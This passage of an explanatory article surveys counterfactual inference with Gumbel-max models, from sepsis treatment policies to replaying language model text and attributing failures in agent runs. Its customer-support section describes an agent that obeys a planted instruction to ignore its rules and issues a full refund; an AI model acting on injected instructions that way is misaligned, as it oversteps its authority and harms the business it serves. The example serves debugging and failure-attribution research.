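The patient was in fact stable, which had probability 0.5, so the answer is 0.377/0.5, or about 0.755. The remaining 0.245 is the probability of discharge.

For longer histories, a computer can do this by drawing sets of random numbers, discarding those that don't reproduce the recorded outcome, and applying the rest to the alternative.

The model always satisfies stability. If i won under the treatment given, then log p_i + g_i exceeds log p_j + g_j. For j to win under the alternative, log q_j + g_j must exceed log q_i + g_i. Adding the two inequalities cancels the random numbers and leaves q_j/p_j > q_i/p_i, which is the condition stability requires for a change.

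### What justifies the choice

The main reasons to use the Gumbel-max model are that it is convenient and its answers look sensible. It works with any set of outcome probabilities, and it rules out results like the stable patients dying from a safer treatment. In 2019, Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that was as general and also satisfied stability, and they left open whether one existed.

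*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), which applies the Gumbel-max model to words, cites later work reporting that other such models do exist. The paper adds a condition that makes the Gumbel-max model unique: the choice must follow a Thurstone model, in which every option gets a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins. The question then is whether outcomes really come about that way. The condition is a natural description of a program that picks its next word by adding random numbers to scores. It is much harder to defend for a patient's body, where one hidden fact, such as a weak heart, might affect the chances of death and discharge together.

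*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) suggests choosing the mechanism by a measurable criterion, such as low variance in the estimated treatment effects. It trains a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max as a special case, and gets less variable estimates than fixed mechanisms give. The estimates therefore take less computation, but their low variance is not evidence that the chosen mechanism describes how patients respond to treatment.

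Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found a case where the Gumbel-max answer looks odd. A system can move to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. From a different starting point, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6, and never to state 1. After state 1 is observed, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, even though the observation seems to give no information about whether state 0 or state 2 would have followed.

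### Bounds over all compatible models

Lally and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model could give. The direct method lists every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and treatment, then searches over the probabilities of these rules. However, the number of rules grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lally and colleagues proved that the search always reduces to short formulas. Without extra assumptions, these are the formulas that gave the range of 0 to 0.8 above.

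They usually add two assumptions. One is stability, which they apply only to the outcome that occurred. The other is counterfactual monotonicity, which requires that observing an outcome never lowers its probability in the imagined case, and that the probability of a possible outcome never rises because it didn't occur. In the example, the probability of discharge is then at most 0.5. Since the stability assumption already rules out death, the patient would have stayed stable with probability at least 0.5.

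| Assumption | Probability of staying stable |
|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.8 |
| stability for the observed outcome, plus monotonicity | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| stability for every possible outcome | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Gumbel-max model | about 0.755 |

The width of the bounds varies between problems. In a sepsis simulation, the bounds on a single step averaged 0.138 in width with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither, so the assumptions hardly mattered. In a grid world where moves often went wrong, the widths were 0.552 with both and 0.646 with neither. Wide bounds are a particular problem for long histories because uncertainty builds up from step to step.

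The researchers also used the bounds to choose treatments, seeking the policy with the best worst-case result for each past patient. Over 100 sepsis histories, the average worst-case reward was 1,660 for this policy and −85 for one based on the Gumbel-max model. The bounds-based policy was almost certain to score higher, since the researchers had designed it to do well in the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how badly a policy can do if it relies on the wrong model of chance. In one sepsis history that ended in disaster, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

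These calculations take the outcome probabilities as known, but a hospital has to estimate them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extended the bounds to cover errors in the estimates. In a grid world, they bounded the reward that a better policy would have earned in 100 past runs. The better policy's true average reward was 333.

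| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the bounds only up to a point, because the gap from 249 to 387 comes entirely from not knowing how chance works in the individual runs.

The extended method can also find the fewest actions that would have had to change for a better result. In one run, an agent walked into a fire. With one action changed, most of the imagined runs avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, which could lead an investigator to blame one decision when a reliable fix required several.

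None of this would have fixed the glucose problem. The bounds cover every way that chance could work given the recorded states, but they assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the result. The simulated doctors saw glucose levels that were missing from the model, so the bounds would have been based on the wrong probabilities. In *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020) consider the related problem of moving a policy to a hospital with few records and an unknown share of diabetic patients. They combine the new hospital's estimates with those from the old one before applying the Gumbel-max model. This improved the resulting policy in the same sepsis simulator, but it relies on patients at the two hospitals having comparable conditions.

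### A clinician and an AI taking turns

So far, a single policy chose all the treatments. In practice, a program is more likely to recommend treatments to a clinician who can overrule it. The effect of a decision by either one then depends partly on how the other would have reacted.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, give the example of an AI that suggests treatment C, after which the patient does badly. A counterfactual calculation might show that the patient would have recovered if the AI had suggested treatment E. But the patient might have recovered because the suggestion alarmed the clinician, who stepped in and gave something else. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that E is the better treatment.

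Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two routes. In their main example, a simulated clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI and given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. To divide up this effect, the method compares three versions of the same history, all with the same noise:

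| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by the clinician and the AI | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| ventilation | as they actually were | 0 |
| ventilation | as they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| vasopressors | as they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The middle version could never happen in a hospital. The patient gets ventilation, but from then on the clinician and the AI make the decisions they would have made if the patient had received vasopressors. The 0.374, about 46% of the total effect, passes through the agents' later decisions. The remaining 0.446, about 54%, passes through the patient's state.

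The two parts always add up to the total, because each is the difference between neighbouring rows. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that they need not add up if the effect through the patient's state is measured in the more obvious way, by giving vasopressors at step 10 and keeping all the later decisions as they were.

The order of the comparisons can therefore affect the split. Suppose the patient would have survived only with both vasopressors at step 10 and different decisions later. Changing only the later decisions would not save the patient, so the method would attribute the whole effect to the patient's state. An investigator who first changed only the treatment at step 10 would also see no improvement, and would attribute the whole effect to the agents. The split is well defined, but it partly reflects a choice about how to count effects that need both changes.

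The researchers then divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. Measuring each agent's effect separately would not work, because the two effects may overlap or depend on each other. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8, the separate effects differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%. For the patient's part, the researchers look for the later state that, if known, would most reduce the uncertainty about the effect. In the example, almost all of the reduction came from the state at step 13, three steps after the decision.

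They suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how vasopressors affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. On that view, the clinician deserves 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. This figure combines the 54.4% that passes through the patient's state and, by subtraction, about 19% that passes through the clinician's own later decisions. The other 26.5% passes through the AI's decisions. The calculation doesn't address whether a clinician should have foreseen the AI's response, which depends on training and professional duty.

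The simulations suggest that the other party's reactions often matter. In the earlier study, a trust parameter set how readily the clinician accepted the AI's treatments. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. In the later study, the clinician's share of the effect fell as trust increased, and reached zero when the clinician never overruled the AI. A real clinician's reactions would be much harder to predict than those of a simulated one with a known policy.

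Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that stability doesn't determine the answers to such questions, so they assume noise monotonicity instead. Under this assumption, each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and a larger noise value never leads to an earlier value in that order. This is the mechanism with a single random number on a line. It gave 0.6 when the outcomes were ordered death, stable, discharge, and 0.8, along with some implausible deaths, when they were ordered stable, death, discharge.

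The choice of order can matter a lot. In a test with six agents moving through a network, where the researchers knew the true order, some wrong orders caused large errors. Reversing the true order caused little error because it doesn't change which outcomes go together.

Nobody knows the true order for the sepsis simulator. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and reached similar conclusions about the average shares of the clinician, the AI and the patient's state. But an average over thousands of decisions can stay the same while the individual answers change, so this doesn't show that the 0.82 for the patient at step 10 would hold under a different order. The researchers suggest that future work could replace such single figures with bounds.

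## A language model's text regenerated with the same random draws

The program that makes a language model's random draws can store them, whereas nobody can record the noise in a patient's body. An investigator can then change one word of the model's text, or the model itself, and regenerate the rest with the original draws.

A language model writes one token at a time. Its neural network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws a special end token.

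All the chance is in the sampler. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* therefore treat the process as a structural causal model, with two equations for each step i:

- D_i = f(S_{i−1}), where D_i is the list of probabilities and S_{i−1} is the text so far.
- T_i = g(D_i, U_i), where T_i is the next token and U_i is the noise for that step.

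As with the two coin models, the probabilities alone don't determine g. Both papers use the Gumbel-max model from the sepsis study, which adds a separate random number to each token's log probability and selects the token with the highest total.

### Two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.6, and the sampler draws A. An investigator then changes an earlier word, which changes the probabilities at this step.

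If A's probability rises to 0.7, the replay always keeps A. The random numbers are the same, A's total has gone up and B's has gone down, so A's total is still higher.

If A's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the replay may switch from A to B. Of 100 runs, 60 originally produced A, and 30 would produce A after the change. Those 30 must all be among the original 60, because the change only makes B more likely, so a run that produced B would produce it again. The replay therefore produces A again in half of those 60 runs.

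| A's probability after the change | Chance of A with the original draws | Chance of A with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The figure of 0.5 applies to someone who knows that the sampler drew A but not which random numbers it used. With the stored numbers, the replay produces one definite result, either A or B.

### Replaying a text

Reusing the original seed is not enough. If the program restarts halfway through a text with that seed, the next token gets the random numbers that went with the first token of the original. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes far less memory than storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary. To find out what the model would have written if one token had been different, their algorithm works as follows:

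1. Copy the original text up to that token, and put in the new one.
2. Run the network on the changed text to get the next probabilities.
3. Restore the generator's state for this step and regenerate the original random numbers.
4. Add them to the log probabilities and append the token with the highest total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end token wins.

Each random draw is tied to a position in the text rather than to a particular word. If the new version needs one extra token to express the same thing, the model generates each later word with the random numbers originally used for the word after it. The replay is then unlikely to return to the original wording.

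Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. In the story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh draws, the wording diverged after a few tokens. With the original draws, the second sentence stayed the same, but Maeve later wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story.

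The new name shifted the probabilities enough to change at least one close choice of token, and the rest of the story followed from there. This result doesn't show that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings. Whether it does is an interventional question, and answering it would require generating many stories with each name and comparing how often they end well.

In a larger test, the researchers changed one token in the first half of each answer to 2,000 questions and, separately, one in the second half. Replays with the original draws stayed closer to the original wording than fresh runs did, both for Llama and for Ministral 8B, another small open model. The same was true with a sampler that puts all the tokens in a fixed order and uses a single random number, although its replays stayed less close than the Gumbel-max sampler's. Restricting the sampler to the most likely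 tokens, as many developers do, removes the guarantee of stability, but replays still stayed closer to the original than fresh runs did.

Chatzi and colleagues also tested the models for bias by having them invent census records. They changed a fictional person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record. In Llama's 114 usable records, men and women had the same median income. But most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. In Ministral's records, Asian Americans would have had less education if they had belonged to another race.

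Changing only a captain's name can alter a story's plot, so some of these changes in income and education may have little to do with sex or race. Editing an irrelevant detail in the same records would show how much income and education change when sex and race stay the same.

### When only the text survives

Most logs contain the text but not the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* gives a method for recovering possible values of the noise, which is the abduction step. The investigator needs the original model, and runs it over the text to get the probabilities at every position. For each position, the method then has three steps:

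1. Draw a total for the token that won. If the scores are log probabilities, this total follows the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log probability, allowing only values below the winner's total.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total. The remainder is its noise.

In the two-token example, one draw might look like this:

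| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the original probabilities | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Log probability | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Noise | 1.31 | 0.72 |
| Total with A at 0.3 and B at 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With this noise, the changed model would have written B. If B's first total had been −1 instead of −0.2, its final total would have been −0.44 and the changed model would still have written A. Over many draws, it still writes A half the time, as before.

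The recovered noise always reproduces the original text if nothing changes. But many sets of random numbers would reproduce it, so the investigator has to repeat the procedure to see how much the answer varies. The method also assumes that the program used a Gumbel-max sampler. If it used another sampler, the answer may differ from what the program would have produced.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, recover noise even from student essays that no language model wrote. They use it to generate a better version of an essay that still resembles the student's own. When teachers saw a difference in similarity between this version and one from a model simply told to make minimal edits, they rated this version closer to the original 62% of the time. The noise is only a stand-in for the student's thought process, and McNichols and colleagues warn against reading the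 results as what the student would have written. They also multiply the noise by a small factor, 0.1 or less in their main tests, so the method controls similarity to the original rather than replaying the same random draws.

### Testing edits to the model

An investigator can also use the recovered noise to regenerate the text with an edited model and the same prompt. This is a sensitive test for side effects of the edit. Two runs with fresh draws usually differ even if the model is unchanged, whereas any difference in a replay with the original noise is due to the edit.

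*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* tests several kinds of edit on Llama 3 8B and on GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model. It uses MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a single fact, to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Other edits shift a model's internal activity to make it more truthful or to make its biographies of men read like those of women. The paper also compares Llama with the version that Meta trained to follow instructions.

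For each edit, they had the original model complete 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences from their openings. Hardly any of these concerned the Louvre or koalas, so a narrow edit should have left them unchanged. MEMIT changed the text least, but its replays still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. One changed word can alter the rest of a sentence, so a few early changes may account for much of the distance, and a 10% difference doesn't mean that the edit affected a tenth of the model's knowledge.

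The researchers then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model moved it to Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the other 45.4%. The edit also often changed details it was not meant to change. In one example, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

The 45.4% may overstate how often the edited model would produce Paris in a fresh run. The researchers selected sentences in which the original model had produced Paris, and a replay is more likely than a fresh run to repeat the original output, just as A recurred in half the replays when its new probability was only 0.3. The difference would be small if the original model had given Paris a probability close to 1.

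### Comparing actions by meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* argues that reusing the random draws for each token can preserve the token an agent chose but not the meaning of its choice. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. An investigator asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the draws makes option 2 more likely because the token "2" was sampled before, even though the agent's first choice was cautious and option 2 is now reckless.

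The proposed alternative adds a variable for the action's meaning, such as cautious or courageous. The investigator infers the noise behind the observed meaning, uses that noise to predict the meaning in the new situation, and then samples an action with that meaning in proportion to its ordinary probability.

Suppose the agent had a 0.625 probability of being cautious in the woods and 0.5 in the jungle (the numbers are invented). By the same arithmetic as with A and B, an agent that was cautious in the woods would be cautious in the jungle with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

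| Option in the jungle | Probability in a fresh run | Probability given caution in the woods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 (face the lion) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 (cautious) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

This arithmetic treats the agent's choice of meaning as a single draw, but the paper's equations give the meaning its own noise, separate from the noise in the action. When the situation and the chosen option fully determine the meaning, as in the paper's game experiments, that separate noise has no effect. The equations, taken literally, would then give the same answer as a fresh run.

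The researchers compared the two approaches on short biographies, after steering GPT2-XL from male to female subjects, and on Reddit comments, after replacing the last token of the prompt. They measured how often the most likely profession or emotion changed.

| Text and model | Changed when comparing by meaning | Changed when replaying tokens |
|---|---|---|
| biographies, GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| comments, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
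| comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

The method still did better than token replay when a language model chose the categories, but by a smaller margin. In the comments from Llama, for example, the category changed 41% of the time with the method and 67% with token replay. The method needs many samples from the model but no access to its internals.

These results show that the method preserves meaning, as it was designed to, but not that the meaning would really have stayed the same. If steering a model towards female subjects makes it turn surgeons into nurses, an investigator looking for side effects needs to see that change, and this method would tend to hide it.

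Token replay is right about the program in the bear example, because with the same random numbers the program would have been more likely to choose option 2. But that result depends on how the numbers happened to line up with the labels, so it is of little use for judging how cautious the agent is. Token replay suits questions about one run of a program. For questions about an agent's character, comparing by meaning is more suitable, provided that caution with bears goes with caution with lions.

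### An agent that acts on a network

Keeping a model's random draws isn't enough if the model acts on something outside itself. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) considers an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, the agent turns it into settings, the network returns measurements such as speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator wants to know what the report would have been if the request had been different.

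There are two sources of noise. The agent's developers can store its random draws, but nobody can store everything that affected the network, such as where the users were and how much data they wanted. Farzaneh and colleagues infer this second kind of noise with a simulator. They run the simulator many times with known noise and train a neural network to work backwards from the settings and measurements to the noise that produced them. The counterfactual then takes four steps:

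1. Infer the network's noise from the actual settings and measurements.
2. Replay the agent on the new request with its stored draws to get new settings.
3. Run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise.
4. Have the agent write its report on the results, again with its stored draws.

The researchers needed true counterfactuals to check the answers against, so their "real" network was a detailed simulation that they could rerun with the same seed. The new method made its estimates with a simplified version of that simulation. With the right noise, the simplified version came closer to the true counterfactuals than a fresh run of the "real" network with new random draws. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 compared the estimated reports with the true ones and picked the new method's report as the closest match 92 times and the fresh run's report 8 times. The new method's average error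 was about half that of the fresh run for speed and about two thirds for delay.

A single estimate can still be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of possible reports. They repeat the procedure with different guesses about the network's noise, keep a report if it is plausible and differs enough from those already in the set, and stop when one looks good enough. They choose the thresholds for these decisions using cases where they know the true counterfactual. If an operator wants at least 90% of the sets to contain an adequate report, for example, the thresholds meet that target with high confidence.

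The guarantee applies only to cases like those used to set the thresholds, and setting them requires true counterfactuals. The researchers had true counterfactuals because they could rerun their "real" network with the same seed. The operator of a physical network can't do that, and would have to set the thresholds on a simulation and hope they also work for the physical network.

### Removing the draws altogether

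*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of random draws by having the model always write the most likely token, so there is no sampling noise to keep or recover. The paper uses this to test explanations of how a model makes decisions, for example how much a candidate's gender affected a program's rating of their CV.

The researchers begin with a structural causal model of invented people. In the CV example, its equations connect variables such as gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes each person's statement from the values of these variables, along with a randomly chosen persona and a template for the structure of the text. The persona and template keep the texts from all sounding alike. The researchers record both, as well as the noise in every equation.

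To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one variable, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same persona and template. Changing a candidate's gender may therefore also change their education and experience. The program under study rates both statements, and the difference between the two ratings is the true effect of the change for that candidate.

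Toker and colleagues built three such datasets, about CVs, diseases and violence against nurses, and used them to test explanations of five models. They scored each explanation both on how far its estimates were from the true effects (0 is perfect) and on how often it put two effects in the right order (1 is perfect).

| Method of explanation | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| find a similar real example, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
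| find a similar real example, using a general text model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| ask a language model to write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On an earlier benchmark, where people wrote the reference counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews, asking a language model to rewrite the text worked better than searching for similar examples. Toker and colleagues suggest that the model did well there because it edits text much as people do. On their own datasets, rewriting the text required guessing what else would have changed along with the variable, and the model ranked effects correctly about as often as expected by chance.

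The counterfactuals are exact only for this invented world. Its equations don't have to match how gender affects careers in reality, because the aim is to explain the program's ratings, but real CVs may be written quite differently from GPT-4o's. Always taking the most likely token also changes the system under study. An agent that normally samples its tokens may take actions that never appear in its most likely text, and explaining one of those actions requires either the stored draws or many repeated runs.

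## A customer-support agent: which step caused the failure

When an agent fails at a task with many steps, a developer needs to know which step went wrong to fix it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it, and writes a polite confirmation. The third step moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the second, so blocking that refund call would still leave an agent that follows planted instructions.

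Shah's tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, looks for the responsible step by restarting the run at each step in turn and letting the agent choose again.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

A cheaper approach is to show the transcript to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers often test this on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of language model agents, each with a label for the earliest step that caused the failure. Shah puts the best accuracy at naming that step at about 14%. Newer models do much better, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found:

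| Model | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of 28 transcripts, so Opus 4.8 is ahead by only one transcript. Even the best models name the wrong step about half the time on short transcripts and more often on long ones.

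Some of this accuracy requires no understanding of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short transcripts, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones. The early score of 14% was therefore no better than a rule that ignores the transcript's content. On parts of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

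That rule does so well because most of the failing agents in τ-bench gave up, and the label marks the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed the runs to look for an action that had made the task impossible to complete. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, so many runs may have no single step that caused the failure. Where such an action existed, naming the last step was right about as often as chance.

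### Redrawing one decision

Shah models a run as a structural causal model. At step k, the agent is in state s_k, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. It draws an action a_k from its policy, and the tool returns a result o_k. At the end, a rule chosen by the user scores the outcome, for example by checking whether a refund went out. The tool offers five interventions on a step:

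- draw the action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history, for example by deleting the planted instruction
- switch to another model from this step onwards

After any of these, the agent makes all its later choices again. One continuation could end well by luck, so the tool runs many and reports the share that end badly, with a confidence interval. For example, if all of 20 continuations end in a refund, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so deciding again at that step might still prevent as many as one refund in six.

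The tool finds the responsible step mainly by using the first intervention, which amounts to resampling from step k. The actual run ended badly, which counts as 1, so the effect of a step is 1 minus the share of continuations that end badly.

### The latest step that still makes a difference

This measure has a trap. Suppose that an agent that has read the planted instruction decides to grant the refund 30% of the time, and always carries out its decision (the numbers are invented). Redrawing each step then gives:

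| Step redrawn | Share of continuations with a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| decide on the refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| write the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the refund. It seems to matter as much as the decision because restarting the run at the lookup also redraws the decision, and redrawing the decision prevents most of the refunds.

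Shah selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, choosing again no longer rescues the run. The rule correctly picks the decision here, and it also found the right step in a synthetic three-step model in which Shah had made the middle step decisive.

The rule ignores how large an effect is. Suppose the agent backs out 2% of the time when it gets a second chance to issue the refund. With 20 continuations, a developer probably wouldn't notice. With 1,000, the effect would clearly differ from zero, and a developer following the rule would blame the step that issues the refund. Comparing each step with the next avoids this. The effect is the same in the first two rows of the table and changes by 0.7 between the second and third, so the decision accounts for all of the effect. With the 2% chance of backing out, the decision would still account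 for nearly all of it.

Redrawing also can't find a mistake that the agent always makes. If the agent grants the refund every time it reads the message, every step has an effect of zero and the rule picks none of them. The developer then has to edit the history instead, in this case by deleting the planted instruction. Suppose that 90% of unchanged replays from the start end in a refund, but none do after the deletion. By the range formula from the file-clearing example, the probability that this refund would have happened anyway is at most 0/0.9 = 0. The message was therefore responsible for the refund, rather than an unlucky draw at one of the agent's steps.

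Real effects can be hard to measure even with many replays. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) compared an agent's actual action with four alternatives at each of 172 points in a text-based household simulation. This took 27,520 continuations, run in two independent sets of 16 per action. The two sets agreed fairly well on the sizes of the effects (a correlation of 0.74) but much less on their order (0.33). Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were clearly different from zero. With that many continuations, an investigator who blamed a step only when its effect was clear would often find no step to blame.

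### When two steps have to go wrong

Shah tested the tool on a second synthetic model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, as they did in the run under investigation. The third step has no influence on the outcome. Shah reports a total effect of 0.91, which implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn.

| Steps kept as they were | Probability of a bad outcome |
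|---|---|
| neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| only the first | 0.3 |
| only the second | 0.3 |
| both | 1 |

Together, the two mistakes raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. If we keep one step bad and redraw the other, the probability falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step appears to contribute 0.7 and the two contributions add up to 1.4. If we then redraw the remaining bad step as well, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.09. Measured this way, each step contributes 0.21 and the two add up to 0.42, so neither sum matches the total effect.

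The Shapley value, used earlier to divide an effect between a clinician and an AI, gives shares that add up to the total effect of 0.91. The mistake counted first adds 0.21 and the one counted second adds 0.7, so averaging over the two orders gives each step (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455. The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step. The rule of the latest step would have blamed only the second mistake, though the run needed both.

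Three steps can be ordered in six ways, but ten steps in more than 3.6 million, so the tool samples orders at random. It runs new continuations for each order because reusing earlier results would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

However, the Shapley value gives the refund call as much blame as the decision it carried out, which is the mistake the tool was meant to prevent. The calculation includes a case where the tool keeps the call but redraws the decision, so the money goes out even if the agent decides against it. Keeping either step guarantees the refund, so with the invented 30%, each gets half of the 0.7. A developer should therefore treat a decision and its execution as one step before dividing the blame.

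Both of Shah's numerical tests use small synthetic models with known answers. They show that the calculations work, but they don't measure how often the tool finds the right step in a real language model's run.

### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agent's action with a better one. A language model that knows the right answer to the task proposes a small correction at the first step, and the system runs on from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction leads to success. The method labels that step as the cause of the failure. It can find mistakes that the agent would make every time, which redrawing the action can't.

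It can also label a harmless step. A helper that knows the answer may be able to make a failed run succeed by changing a step before anything has gone wrong, for instance by having the support agent check the refund policy before it looks up the order. A harmless step can also be labeled by luck, because the published procedure tries each correction only once. If a fresh continuation succeeds 10% of the time whatever the correction, trying one correction at each of five harmless early steps has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of producing at least one success.

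Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to read transcripts, using these labels and runs in which they had deliberately introduced an error at a known step. On Who&When, the model identified the right step in 20.7% of the long transcripts. On the short ones, it did so in 42.9% when given the correct answer to the task and 37.3% when not. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% on the short transcripts without the answer. Feedback from the small model raised the performance of three existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

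In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online shop in which agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed repeatedly. They asked 13 language models to choose one step in each run and replace its action. The original agent then continued from there five times. To control for luck, it also continued five times from the same step with its original action.

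The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over this comparison, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking. Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 28% of the time. Without the comparison, those successes would have been attributed to the diagnosis. In one run, the agent left something out of an email at step 43. Seven models each wrote a replacement email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of the continuations succeeded, compared with three in five with the original refund.

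This test measures whether a model can repair a run, and a good repair may come at a later step than the mistake. Of the models tested, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the majority of the others, but it ranked only eighth at repairing runs.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to find the responsible step without rerunning the system. They estimate from the logs which steps influence which others, then calculate what would have happened if a given agent or step had performed normally. Their method identifies the right step in 36.2% of the short Who&When transcripts and 18.2% of the long ones, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best GPT-4o prompt they tried.

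The paper's reasoning is hard to follow where it reverses the direction of data flow to get the direction of causation. In its own example, an agent causes a second agent's failure by passing it bad data, so causation runs in the same direction as the data. The reversal does improve accuracy, perhaps because it helps the method search backwards from a symptom.

The most convincing evidence comes from replaying 50 failed runs. GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method identified as the cause of each failure, and the task ran again from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random change.

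### What a replay has to restore

Every method that reruns an agent assumes it can return to the same situation, which is difficult when the language model runs on a provider's servers. Even at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of addition. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, as the captain's new name did in the story.

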